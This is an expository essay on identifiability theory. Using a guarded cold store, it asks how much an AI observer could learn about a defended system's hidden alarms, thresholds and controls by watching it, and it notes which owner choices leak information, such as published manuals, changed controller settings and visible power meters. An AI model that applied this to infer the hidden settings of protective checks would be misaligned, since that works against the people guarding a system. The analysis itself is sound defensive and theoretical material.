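# What an AI can and cannot infer about a defended system by watching it

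## What passive observation is, and what it means for a mechanism to be identifiable

Identifiability theory is the study of what an observer could learn about a hidden mechanism from unlimited data of a given kind. Some features of a mechanism cannot be recovered, however patient or skilled the observer, because a mechanism with different features would have produced the same data. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1940s because they could seldom experiment on the markets they studied, and engineers, biologists and computer scientists later produced their own versions. The theory bears on the claim that a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, could learn how a defence works by watching it.

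A guarded cold store for medicines is a small example of a *defended system*, which is a system with protective parts (alarms, thresholds, inspections, secrets) that its owner wants to hide from an observer. A controller reads the air temperature and adjusts the compressor to hold it at about −20 °C. An alarm trips if the air warms to a certain temperature, which only the owner knows. A bolt holds the door, a keypad code draws the bolt, and a status light beside the bolt shows whether it is open or shut. Inspectors come on days that the owner picks by lot. The store's *mechanism* consists of its internal parts and the rules by which they produce its behaviour. An AI receives pictures of the store from a camera across the road, and the question is how much it could learn from them.

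### Kinds of access

What the AI can learn depends first of all on its access to the store.

| Access | In the cold store | Passive? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing outputs | The camera shows the outside thermometer, the status light and the inspectors' visits | Yes |
| Seeing inputs and outputs | The AI also has records of what acts on the store, such as the weather and each delivery | Yes |
| Having documents about the design | The AI has the alarm maker's manual or a wiring diagram | It disturbs nothing, but it is not observation of the store |
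| Sending queries | The AI can have someone change an input and can see the response | No |
| Possessing the mechanism | The AI has the alarm unit on a bench, to open and to test | No |

*Passive observation* means recording what a system does without affecting its inputs, settings or surroundings. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the economist Trygve Haavelmo contrasted the experiments that economists would like to make with "the stream of experiments that Nature is steadily turning out", which they merely watch. Such observations show what people and firms actually do, but not what they would do under other circumstances. The camera likewise records how the alarm behaves at the temperatures that happen to occur.

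A query is an *intervention*, meaning that the observer sets an input or a part of the system from outside, independently of the system's own state, and sees what follows. An observer who only sees inputs can infer less than one who chooses them. For example, if deliveries come only when the store is running cold, a record of deliveries and temperatures mixes the effect of opening the door with the reason for opening it, and separating them requires a causal model.

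Documents such as manuals are hard to classify. Reading a manual doesn't affect the store, but it doesn't show how the store behaves either. It narrows down the mechanisms the store might have. An AI trained on a large body of text already has a good deal of this kind of knowledge, such as how alarm makers usually build alarms and which settings owners tend to choose. So even when an AI is reported to have "only watched", its conclusions rarely come from watching alone.

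### Equivalent mechanisms

Each mechanism the store might have gives every possible record a probability. Two mechanisms are *observationally equivalent* if every record has the same probability under both. For example, if the air in the store never gets warmer than −15 °C in ordinary running, an alarm that trips at −10 °C and one that trips at −8 °C both stay silent, so they produce the same record.

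A feature of a mechanism is *identifiable* if it is the same in every mechanism compatible with unlimited data of the given kind. The exact trip temperature of this alarm is not identifiable from the camera's pictures. An observer who already knows that the alarm works can identify from the pictures that the trip temperature is above −15 °C, but the alarm's silence does not show that it works.

Both definitions go back to Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*. Let P(m) be the probabilities that mechanism m gives to the possible records, and let q(m) be the feature of interest. Mechanisms m and m′ are equivalent when P(m) = P(m′), and q is identifiable when P(m) = P(m′) always implies q(m) = q(m′). Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, showed that identifiability can be defined without probabilities. The definition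 needs a set of possible worlds, a rule giving what the observer would know in each world, and a rule giving the value in each world of the quantity the observer wants to learn. That quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every world consistent with what the observer knows. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, found over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics alone.

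Equivalent mechanisms can differ in ways that matter a great deal. Koopmans (1949), in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, took a market in which an observer sees only the price p and the quantity sold q. To put illustrative numbers to it, let the buyers follow q = 10 − p + u and the sellers q = 2 + p + v, where u and v are chance disturbances that nobody sees. Each observation is a point where the two lines cross. Koopmans imagined a prankster who adds two-thirds of the buyers' equation to one-third of the sellers' and presents the result as the buyers' equation:

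q = 22/3 − p/3 + (2u + v)/3

A second mixture, of two-fifths and three-fifths, yields a false equation for the sellers:

q = 26/5 + p/5 + (2u + 3v)/5

Every observation that satisfies the true equations also satisfies the false ones, so no number of observations can distinguish them. In the false equations, buyers still buy less when the price rises, as expected, but they respond only a third as strongly as in the true ones.

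More knowledge of the mechanism might make it identifiable. Koopmans noted that the prankster fails if the observer knows that the two disturbances are independent, because the mixed disturbances are not. The buyers' equation also becomes identifiable if the observer sees something, such as rainfall, that affects supply but not demand. This works only if rain really does affect supply. Identifiability therefore depends on what the observer already knows about the mechanism, and sometimes on which mechanism is the true one. Koopmans and Reiersol warned that the observer's assumptions should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon, and perhaps on simplicity, but not on the wish to identify something.

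### Why a better reasoner does no better

No reasoner can separate equivalent mechanisms, and the proof is short. Suppose the observer's method, given the record, answers "−10" with probability a and "−8" with probability b. The record has the same probabilities under either alarm, so a and b are the same whichever alarm is installed. Since a and b add up to at most 1, at least one of them is no more than a half, and the method is wrong at least half the time when that answer is the correct one. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, uses the same argument to prove the general result that if two equivalent mechanisms disagree about a feature, any method errs at least half the time on one of them, at every sample size. The proof applies to every method, however simple or powerful. With k equivalent settings, the same argument gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/k on one of them.

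This is a statement about the worst case, and an observer can do well in practice by guessing from prior knowledge. Suppose the maker ships its alarms set to −10 °C and few owners change the setting, so that −10 is four times as probable as −8 before any watching. By Bayes' rule, the odds after watching are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the record's probabilities under the two settings. For equivalent mechanisms that ratio is exactly 1, so the odds stay at four to one however long the AI watches. An owner can remove the advantage of prior knowledge by choosing the setting at random.

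An observer can choose among equivalent mechanisms by picking the simplest, but McCormick treats this preference for simplicity as one more assumption that the observer should declare. That seems right, because although the preference has worked well in physics, an owner with something to protect has no reason to keep the mechanism simple.

Predicting data accurately doesn't prove that you have found the mechanism behind them. McCormick illustrates this with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel bred hybrids of round yellow and wrinkled green peas with one another, the four combinations of shape and colour appeared in the proportions 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule of inheritance predicts those proportions. So does a rule without inheritance, in which two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, each give the more common form with probability 3/4. If a hybrid is instead crossed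 with a wrinkled green plant, Mendel's rule predicts a quarter of each combination, but the coin rule still predicts 9:3:3:1.

McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on simulated data from the hybrids alone, then tested them on the other cross. Networks that had predicted the hybrids' offspring about equally well made different predictions for the new cross, and on average they gave nearly half the probability to round yellow peas. Networks trained on both crosses came close to the correct probabilities, a quarter for each type of pea. Part of the disagreement in the first group may come from neural networks' general tendency to extrapolate badly. An AI at the cold store could similarly forecast next year's thermometer readings to a tenth of a degree without knowing where the alarm trips.

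### How much a record can hold

Observation reveals many features only in part, and information theory measures how much it reveals. The unit is the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the alarm's dial has 1,024 positions and the observer thinks them all equally likely, the observer needs 10 bits to identify the setting, because 2^10 = 1,024. The *mutual information* I(V; Y) between the setting V and the record Y is the average number of bits by which the record reduces the observer's uncertainty about the setting.

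Now let W be the answer at which the observer finally arrives. If W depends on the setting only by way of the record, then

I(V; W) ≤ I(V; Y)

This is the *data-processing inequality*. However much the AI sharpens the pictures, simulates the store or reasons, it gains no information about the setting beyond what the record held. This assumes that the AI has no other source of information about the setting. If it has also read the owner's notes, the notes belong in Y. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version for an observer who chooses each input based on earlier results. There too, the observer's answer holds no more information about the setting than the inputs and outputs together. The inequality therefore also applies to an experimenter, who has a richer record to work from than a passive observer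 does.

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had reached much the same conclusion without the formula in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which set out a theory of the black box, a system not wholly open to direct observation. The investigator keeps a protocol, a timed list of the box's inputs and outputs. According to *The Black Box*, a page of notes on the relevant chapter, Ashby concluded that all obtainable knowledge of the box comes from re-coding the protocol, "and nothing more".

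Fano's inequality converts missing bits into mistakes. For M equally likely possibilities, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

1 − (I(V; W) + 1) / log₂ M

with the information in bits. Suppose that the record holds 2 bits about the dial with 1,024 positions. By the data-processing inequality the answer holds at most 2 bits as well, so the probability of error is at least 1 − (2 + 1)/10 = 0.7. The best reasoner there could be, with that record and nothing else, names the wrong position at least seven times in ten.

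An observer's actual probability of error can be well above Fano's bound. If the 2 bits are the answers to two yes-or-no questions, the record can take only four forms, which support at most four different best guesses among 1,024 positions, so the probability of error is above 0.99. The bound is lower because it must also hold in cases where 2 bits reduce the error more. For example, a camera that catches the owner's hand on the dial one time in five, and otherwise shows nothing useful, also supplies 2 bits on average but leaves an error of about 0.8. Scarlett and Cevher's formula for yes-or-no observations shows that an observer needs at least 8 of them to bring the error down to one in ten.

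### Three kinds of ignorance

If an AI has watched the store for a year and still cannot determine some feature of it, the cause may be any of three problems that look alike from outside.

The observer may lack the computation to extract an answer that its record already determines. Mutual information counts such an answer as present, however hard it is to extract. A similar problem arises in the mathematics of identifiability. *Generalizing the differential algebra approach to input-output equations in structural identifiability* (Eisenberg, 2013) considers how to decide whether an observer could recover a model's parameters from perfect, noise-free data. The standard method eliminates the unobserved variables until only inputs, outputs and parameters remain, but for complex models the algebra becomes unmanageable. The paper proves that other ways of deriving such equations lead to the same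 conclusion, and some of them were fast enough to settle models that the standard method could not, without any new data. Greater intelligence removes this kind of ignorance if it has enough machines and time, but some secrets depend on no observer ever having enough.

The AI may instead be short of data. Take the average number of inspections in a year. If visits come independently at a steady rate, the typical error in an estimate of that rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of visits seen: 50 per cent after 4 visits, 5 per cent after 400. Intelligence helps here up to a point. A careless observer counts the inspectors who cross the picture by daylight, and a careful one also notices fresh tyre tracks in the morning, so the same pictures go further. Past that point the only remedy is to wait for more visits. (The date of the next inspection is another matter. Until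 the owner draws the lot there is no date to discover.)

The feature may also not be identifiable, in which case waiting does not help either. Koopmans isolated this case by supposing that the observer knows the exact probability of every observation, which growing samples approach but never reach. Anything the observer still cannot determine is beyond inference from data of that kind, however intelligent the observer is. Suppose a cold store never warms past −15 °C and its temperature alarm stays silent. Neither a person nor a superintelligence can learn from watching it whether the alarm trips at −10 °C or −8 °C. If the superintelligence guesses better, it is because of something it already knew about alarms.

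## Internal parts that do not show separately in the output

A silent alarm's setting stays hidden because the alarm does nothing. Other parts of a mechanism run all the time and affect everything the camera records, but the output shows only their combined effect. Bellman and Åström (1970) named this problem in *On Structural Identifiability*. They asked how much an observer can learn about a system's internal structure from its inputs and outputs, and which experiments would determine the internal couplings uniquely. They paid particular attention to compartmental models, which describe material moving between connected compartments, such as a drug passing between blood and tissue.

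### Identifiability with perfect data

The observer is assumed to know the form of the equations that govern the system, but not the constants in them, called *parameters*. Let y(t; p) be the output at time t when the parameters have the values p. In Eisenberg's version of the definition, a parameter is *globally* structurally identifiable if, for almost every set of true values p* and almost all starting conditions, y(t; p) = y(t; p*) at all times only when that parameter has the same value in p as in p*. It is *locally* structurally identifiable if a finite number of its values fit the output, and non-identifiable if infinitely many do. "Almost" excludes exceptional cases, such as a system that starts at zero, receives no input and so never changes.

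Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson (2019), in *Input-output equations and identifiability of linear ODE models*, give an example of a model that is locally but not globally identifiable. Material enters one tank at a known rate, and from there it either leaks out or flows to a second tank, which flows back into the first. The observer sees only the amount in the second tank. Perfect data determine the forward rate, but only the sum and product of the leak rate and the return rate. If the sum is 5 and the product is 6, one of these rates is 2 and the other is 3, but the observer can't tell which is which.

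No camera records the exact output at every moment, but it is useful to assume such perfect data. If an internal part cannot be inferred from perfect data, it cannot be inferred from any real record of the same output. Even when perfect data would be enough, real data may be too poor.

Jacquez and Greif (1985), in *Numerical Parameter Identifiability and Estimability*, stress that identifiability is a property of a model and particular experiments together. They complain that the common phrase "system identifiability" confuses the issue.

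### Two stores with the same thermometer readings

Suppose the cold store has a front room, whose thermometer the camera can read, and a vault behind it that the camera cannot see. To keep feedback out of the example, let the compressor run at constant power, so that each room has a resting temperature to which it returns after a disturbance. Let x₁ be the number of degrees by which the front room is above its resting temperature, and x₂ the same for the vault. With time in hours and a prime for the rate of change,

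x₁′ = −a x₁ + b x₂

x₂′ = c x₁ − d x₂

Here a and d are the rates at which the front room and the vault lose warmth, b is how strongly the vault warms the front room, and c is how strongly the front room warms the vault. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) uses the same pair of equations to show how the *input-output method* eliminates the variables the observer cannot see.

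Differentiating the equation for the front room gives x₁″ = −a x₁′ + b x₂′. Replacing x₂′ by its own equation gives x₁″ = −a x₁′ + bc x₁ − d(b x₂). The front room's equation also says that b x₂ = x₁′ + a x₁, so the vault's temperature drops out:

x₁″ + (a + d) x₁′ + (ad − bc) x₁ = 0

This is the *input-output equation*. Everything in it apart from the coefficients is visible, so perfect data determine a + d and ad − bc. They determine nothing else, and two numbers cannot fix four parameters. Here are two stores that agree on both:

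| | a | b | c | d | a + d | ad − bc | x₁ at start | x₂ at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Store B | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In both stores the front room starts one degree too warm and cools at first by 2 degrees an hour (−3 + 1 in store A, −2.5 + 0.5 in store B). The same equation with the same starting value and slope has only one solution, so the thermometers agree for ever:

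x₁(t) ≈ 0.724 e^(−1.38t) + 0.276 e^(−3.62t)

After an hour, the vault is 0.29 degrees above its resting temperature in store A and 0.19 degrees above it in store B.

Infinitely many other stores have the same readings. In each, d = 5 − a, b and c can be any pair whose product is a(5 − a) − 5, and the vault's starting temperature is adjusted to fit. Since each room warms the other, b and c are both positive, which is possible only if a lies between about 1.38 and 3.62. The readings therefore rule out values of a outside that range, but they cannot narrow it further.

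### What a known input adds

Now put a heater in the front room and let u be the known rate at which it warms the air. The same elimination gives

x₁″ + (a + d) x₁′ + (ad − bc) x₁ = u′ + d u

The parameter d is now the coefficient of u, so the observer can recover it. Subtracting it from a + d gives a, and the remaining coefficient then gives the product bc, though not b and c separately. Under steady heating with u = 1, the front room's resting temperature rises by d/(ad − bc) degrees, which is 0.4 in store A and 0.5 in store B, so this experiment distinguishes the two stores when years of watching alone could not.

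Which parameters an observer can infer depends on which room is heated. With the heater in the vault, the right-hand side becomes b u, so the observer can determine b but cannot separate a, c and d. Stores A and B have the same b, so the front thermometer's readings would never distinguish them, whatever the vault heater did. With heaters in both rooms, the observer can determine all four parameters.

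This algebra requires a known input, but the observer need not have chosen it. A passive watcher who knows how much warmth each delivery brings into the front room has much the same advantage as someone with a heater, if the deliveries vary enough (engineers call this persistent excitation). An observer who can choose the inputs may do better by working out beforehand which ones would distinguish between the remaining possibilities. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes an AI agent that selects its experiments this way.

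An extra sensor or knowledge of the design can replace the heater. If the camera could also read a thermometer in the vault, every quantity in the two original equations except the four parameters would be visible, and all four would be identifiable. An observer who finds d in the manufacturer's manual obtains a and bc, exactly as from heating the front room, so an owner who keeps strangers away from the heater may still give away the same information by publishing the manual. *Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (2014) proves that, for a large family of compartmental models, adding inputs, adding outputs or removing leaks can produce an identifiable model. Removing a leak helps because it leaves one fewer rate to find.

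### Parts missing from the record

The vault at least affects the front thermometer, but some parts of a mechanism have no effect on the record at all. A system is linear if doubling an input doubles the response and the responses to separate inputs add up. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), Kalman proved that the internal state of any linear system divides into four parts, according to whether the inputs can affect a part and whether the part can affect the outputs. The cold store loosely illustrates this division, with warmth from deliveries as the input and everything the camera sees as the output.

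| Do inputs affect it? | Does it affect outputs? | Example | Does it show in the response to inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The air in the front room | Yes |
| Yes | No | A device that logs the vault's temperature for the owner | No |
| No | Yes | A timer that lights a lamp every night | No, although the camera sees the lamp |
| No | No | A sealed clock with its own battery | No |

Kalman's main theorem is that when a system starts at rest, its response to inputs identifies only the part that the inputs affect and that affects the output. One of the examples is an electrical network containing an inductor and a capacitor in exact balance. If the network starts at rest, its current stays proportional to its voltage, as in a resistor. Energy moves about inside, but anyone who measured only voltage and current would conclude that the network was a resistor. A hidden part can be heading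 for failure while the output looks steady, and Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed engineers' neglect of such parts for "numerous inaccurate stability analyses".

Even the driven and visible part can be identified only up to a change of internal coordinates, as stores A and B show. The vault's temperature above resting in store B always equals that in store A minus half the front room's temperature above resting (at the start, 1 − ½ = 0.5). Replacing x₂ by x₂ − x₁/2 turns the equations of store A into those of store B and leaves x₁ unchanged. Any other fraction would give another store with the same readings. The heater in the front room lets the observer tell these stores apart because the observer knows that it warms only the front room. After the change of coordinates, the same heater would also have to cool the vault directly,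 which it does not do.

So the observer separates the parts by using knowledge of the design to rule out other coordinates. *On Structural Identification* (Travis and Haddock, 1981) gives a test for when this works. If the input affects every part of a system and every part affects the output, the system's parameters are identifiable exactly when no other system that the model allows is related to it by a change of coordinates.

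A part that no input reaches can still affect the output if it is already active when observation begins. Ovchinnikov and colleagues describe two tanks that both drain into a third. The experimenter pours liquid into one of the two and measures the level in the third. If the other tank starts empty, its drainage rate never affects the measurements. If it starts with liquid in it, the rate is identifiable. An owner who relied on the standard analysis, which considers only responses from rest, would wrongly conclude that the rate was hidden in the second case too.

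### When the input-output method is wrong

The input-output method can err in the opposite direction because it assumes that the data determine every coefficient of the input-output equation, and sometimes they don't. Ovchinnikov and colleagues proved that the assumption holds for linear models with one output, so the result for the two-room store is sound. They also found a simple two-output model where the assumption fails.

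In that model, radioactive material decays at rate a, arrives at an unknown constant rate b, and escapes through a hole at a constant rate w, which the observer can measure. A detector reads y = c x, where x is the amount of material and c depends on what lies between the material and the detector. The readings obey

y′ = −a y + cb − c w

The method counts cb and c as separate coefficients, as they would be if w varied. But w is constant, so the data determine only c(b − w). When w = 1, the values c = 2 and b = 4 give the same readings as c = 1 and b = 7 with twice as much material. DAISY, a program that applies the method, nevertheless reported that a, b and c were all globally identifiable. Eisenberg had presented the coefficients as complete information about identifiability for a wide class of models, but this example shows that the claim needs conditions.

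*Parameter identifiability and input-output equations* (Ovchinnikov, Pogudin and Thompson, 2020) shows that the method is reliable if the model has no conserved quantity, such as the constant w, that can be written as a ratio of polynomials. The paper also proves that the method never misses anything identifiable, so it can only err by overstating what an observer can infer. For one oscillator, for example, it reports a single value of a constant although two values fit. If the model is right, an owner can therefore rely on the method when it finds a parameter non-identifiable.

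### Unknown laws and unknown sensors

An observer often doesn't know the form of the equations either. Modellers now commonly put a neural network in place of an unknown law and train it on data, and Loman and colleagues extended structural identifiability to such cases, where the unknown is a whole function. Their simplest example is a substance that stimulates its own production by an unknown law f and decays at an unknown rate d:

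x′ = f(x) − d x

Even an observer who sees x perfectly can learn only the total, f(x) − d x. A network trained on the data will reproduce this total, but the data cannot separate production, f(x), from decay, d x, because adding x to f(x) and 1 to d leaves the equation unchanged.

In another of their models, the choice of sensor decides the matter:

x₁′ = f(x₂) − c x₁

x₂′ = x₁ − d x₂

An observer who sees only x₂ can recover only c + d and the combination f(x₂) − cd x₂. An observer who sees only x₁ can recover c, d and all of f, provided that d is not zero and that f is locally invertible and not a straight line. Loman and colleagues checked this on simulated data from eight starting conditions. The fitted models matched the visible variable closely in both cases. With x₁ visible, the 25 best fits agreed on f. With x₂ visible, they gave widely different versions of f, and the predictions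 for x₁ were wrong. Knowing the starting values of both variables would have let the observer of x₂ recover c, d and f as well, because at the first instant d is the only unknown in the equation for x₂′.

A curved law is easier to recover than a straight one. If f is a straight line, the model is essentially the two-room store again, and changes in f can compensate for changes in c and d. If f is curved and x₁ is the visible variable, changes in f cannot compensate in this way. Complicated behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily protect a defended system, and it can reveal parameters that an observer could not separate if the behaviour were simpler.

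An observer may not know how its sensor's readings relate to the quantity being measured. Suppose the camera cannot read the thermometer and sees only frost on a pipe, which thickens as the store gets colder, by a rule the observer doesn't know. *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) shows that such an observer can still identify some properties of the system. The unknown sensor distorts the scale of the readings but not their timing. Near a resting point the distortion is almost proportional, so the frost settles at the same exponential rate as the temperature, and the observer can identify that rate without knowing the temperature in degrees. For a radioactive chain watched through a faulty detector, the paper proves that both decay rates are identifiable and that the detector's response is known up to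 a scale factor. A single reading of a known quantity fixes the scale.

Results vary across the other models in the same paper. In a standard epidemic model, infections are observed only indirectly, for example through wastewater measurements, and the function relating the two is unknown. The recovery rate is identifiable without further information, and the infection rate is identifiable if the observer knows the population size. In a predator–prey model observed through signs of the predators, the strength of predation is unidentifiable even if the observer can also count the prey directly. In a biological oscillator with three hidden components, observed only through a fluorescent protein, all six unknown constants are identifiable, as is the unknown law by which the oscillator drives the protein's production. One indirect signal can thus reveal an entire mechanism to an observer who knows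 the form of its equations, so an owner cannot assume that a part is safe just because no sensor measures it directly.

### Data that are merely too noisy

All these results assume perfect data. *Practical identifiability* is whether an observer can estimate a parameter reliably from the limited, noisy data available. In the two-room store example, steady heating in the front room makes the thermometers of stores A and B differ by 0.1 degrees. If each reading has a typical random error of 0.2 degrees, one reading cannot reliably tell the stores apart, but the average of 100 independent readings can, because its typical error is only 0.02 degrees. With the heater off, the difference is exactly zero, so no amount of averaging can distinguish the stores.

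Practical failures range from mild to nearly impossible to overcome. If the two stores differed by 0.01 degrees under heating, the observer would need a hundred times as many readings for the same confidence. Jacquez and Greif note that a parameter can be identifiable and still be hard to estimate, because changes in other parameters nearly cancel its effect. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026) therefore recommends settling structural identifiability first, then testing how tightly the actual data constrain each parameter. It also warns modellers not to treat structural non-identifiability as a numerical or software fault, because better software cannot fix it.

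Better data resolve practical non-identifiability. In simulations of a self-activating system, *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) recovered both the parameters and an unknown function once the data were good enough. A defence that depends on noise therefore weakens as the observer gets better cameras and longer records.

A passive observer also cannot choose the inputs. *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) proves that the parameters of a model from education research are structurally identifiable when the inputs vary enough, and it recovers them exactly under designed inputs. Estimating the same parameters from passively collected data can fail.

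## Feedback that hides what it controls

The two-room store example left out the controller, which adjusts the compressor when the temperature drifts. Engineers call a system with such a controller a *closed loop*. The better the controller works, the less the temperature varies, and the less an observer can learn from it about how the store responds to warmth and cooling.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller that adjusted its action O to hold a quantity P at zero against a random disturbance D, with P = O + D. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between O and P was 0.002, although each acts directly on the other. The correlation between D and P was 0.043, which is also indistinguishable from zero in a run of that length. Yet the correlation between O and D was −0.999, although D affects O only through P. Someone inferring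 causes from these correlations would link D directly to O and leave out P, which is almost exactly the wrong structure.

These figures show only that one method fails. In Kennaway's system, O changes at a rate exactly proportional to −P, so an observer with a detailed enough record could find the controller's rule by plotting that rate against P.

The correlation of −0.999 also matters to an owner because the variation missing from the temperature reappears in the controller's effort. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect in a heat exchanger, which passes heat from a hot fluid to a cold one and gradually clogs with deposits. The clogging should leave the outgoing cold stream cooler, but a controller keeps that stream's temperature steady by sending in hotter fluid on the other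 side. Data from ordinary running determine the heat-transfer coefficient, which falls as deposits build up, but not the complete equations of the process and its controller. The observer measures four temperatures and knows the flow rates and other constants, so the coefficient is the only unknown in the energy balance. In simulations, a neural network with the energy balance built in recovered the coefficient as it changed. Similarly, an owner who hides the store's thermometer but leaves its electricity meter in view may reveal how well the insulation is holding up.

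### One equation for two unknowns

Let y(t) be the number of degrees by which the store is above its set temperature at hour t. Let u(t) be the compressor's departure from its normal power, counted as negative when it cools harder. Suppose that

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t)

Here a is the share of a deviation that would survive an hour at normal power, b is the strength of the compressor's effect, and e(t) is a chance disturbance, independent from hour to hour. The controller follows the simplest possible rule, u(t) = −k y(t), where k is its *gain*. Substituting this rule gives

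y(t+1) = (a − bk) y(t) + e(t)

Only the combination a − bk affects the temperature record. A watcher who also sees the compressor's power learns k, but nothing more, because the power is always −k times the temperature. Two stores show what this leaves open:

| | a | b | a − bk when k = 0.8 | a − bk when k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Store D | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

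Store C has better insulation and a compressor with twice the effect. With the gain at 0.8, a deviation halves every hour in both stores, and an observer cannot distinguish them using any record of temperature and power.

Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, worked through nearly the same example. For any number c, the values a + ck and b + c fit the data as well as a and b do. Like Koopmans's prankster, anyone can add a multiple of u + ky to the store's equation without changing its predictions, because u + ky is always zero. Knowing the gain k doesn't help determine a and b, but if a is known, b follows from a − bk.

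A watcher who ignores the feedback loop can get a false answer instead of none. When k = 0.8, a plot of temperature against compressor power is a straight line with slope −1.25. This line is the inverse of the controller's rule and contains no information about the store. Gustavsson and colleagues describe this as the typical failure of methods that rely on correlations or frequency spectra and do not build in the direction of cause. Plotting the *next* hour's temperature against power gives a slope of −0.625 for both stores, when the true effects are 0.5 and 0.25. The sign is also wrong, so the compressor appears to warm the store when it cools harder.

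### What a change of setting reveals

Suppose the owner then turns the gain down to 0.4, perhaps to reduce wear on the compressor. Each hour a deviation now shrinks to 0.7 of its size in store C and to 0.6 in store D. After a month of hourly readings, the watcher's estimate of this fraction has a typical error of about 0.03, so it can probably tell which store it is watching, which it could not have done with a century of readings at the old setting.

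The watcher doesn't need a list of candidates either. In store C, the two settings give the equations a − 0.8b = 0.5 and a − 0.4b = 0.7. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.4b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. The owner's adjustment was a natural experiment, meaning that it gave the watcher the information an experiment would have.

This works for linear processes in general. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström (1974), in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control*, proved that switching between different linear controllers can always make a process as identifiable as it would be without feedback. The number of controllers needed depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. Gustavsson and colleagues put it at no fewer than 1 + (inputs ÷ outputs), given suitably chosen controllers and no outside signal entering the loop. One compressor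 and one thermometer require two controller settings, and three compressors with one thermometer require four.

Two controller settings are enough to identify a process with one input and one output, even if it has fifty parameters. There are two unknowns at each frequency: how the process responds to its input and how it responds to chance disturbances. Each setting supplies one equation at every frequency. The watcher doesn't need to work out the controller either. Ljung and colleagues showed that fitting the process directly, as if there were no feedback, identifies as much as first modelling the whole loop. At the cold store, a watcher could fit y(t+1) to y(t) and u(t) over the entire record without noticing when the setting changed.

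A watcher with a short list of possible mechanisms may not need any change of setting. Battistelli and Tesi (2015), in *Switching Control for Parameter Identifiability of Uncertain Systems*, report that almost any constant linear controller distinguishes the members of a finite list, under mild conditions. Stores C and D, for example, look the same only at a gain of 0.8. At 0.79 their hourly factors are 0.505 and 0.5025, a difference so small that a watcher would need over a century of hourly readings to be reasonably sure of it. When the parameters can take a continuous range of values, a single constant controller generally fails. Battistelli and Tesi prove that switching among 2M + 1 controllers is then nearly always enough for M unknown parameters. This gives five controllers for the store. Two are enough there, but the bound covers a very wide class of systems.

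Some watchers see outputs but not inputs, and for them the owner's published settings can fill the gap. Woo (2026), in *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks*, applies this to leveraged investment funds, whose mandates oblige them to trade as prices move, which moves prices further. The watcher sees the prices and not the trades. But the funds disclose their assets and leverage, which determine a gain γ, and a known share θ of the price movement that they cause later reverses. To a first approximation, the slope relating an early price movement to the later one is

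c − θφγ

where φ is the effect of the trades on prices and c is a constant link with other causes. This has the same form as a − bk. While γ stays constant, infinitely many pairs of c and φ fit equally well. Once γ changes and the watcher knows its new value, φ can be separated from c.

Woo has to assume that the gains change for reasons unrelated to the disturbances, and that c doesn't change with them. Inferences from a change of setting at the cold store need a similar assumption. Suppose the owner of store C turns the gain down to 0.4 just as a worn door seal lowers a from 0.9 to 0.8. The hourly factor is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a watcher who assumes that only the setting changed will confidently conclude that it is looking at store D. Owners often change settings because something else has changed, such as the season, so a watcher can't always assume that the setting is the only thing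 that changed.

### Inputs that vary enough

An outside signal can replace a change of setting if it varies enough, a condition called *persistent excitation*. A signal is persistently exciting of order m if no weighted sum of m successive values, with fixed weights that are not all zero, stays at zero throughout. A constant signal has order 1, because each value minus the one before is zero. A sine wave has order 2, because any two successive values determine the next. Each additional frequency adds 2 to the order.

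A linear process of order n, whose next output depends on its last n outputs and last n inputs, has 2n coefficients. If the input is free of feedback, n different frequencies are enough to determine them, because the response at each frequency gives two numbers, its size and its delay. The cold store is a process of order 1, so one sine wave in the compressor's power would determine both a and b. Constant compressor power would determine only the level at which the temperature settles, b/(1 − a) degrees per unit of power, which is 5 both for store C and for a store with a = 0.8 and b = 1.

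Under feedback, however, an input can vary at every frequency and still be useless for identifying the process. Chance disturbances keep moving the store's temperature, and the controller passes all of that variation on to the compressor. This makes the compressor's power persistently exciting of every order, but a and b remain unidentifiable because the temperature fully accounts for the power. The watcher needs the input to vary *independently* of the temperature. Gustavsson and colleagues proved that the process is identifiable under any controller if as many independent outside signals enter the loop as the process has inputs, and those signals vary enough. The signals can be changes to the set temperature or random noise in the controller. The watcher doesn't have to measure them separately as long as it sees the input they affect.

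An owner who adds random jitter to the compressor's power to confuse a watcher may therefore help the watcher instead. If the watcher can see the power, the jitter supplies the independent variation that was missing.

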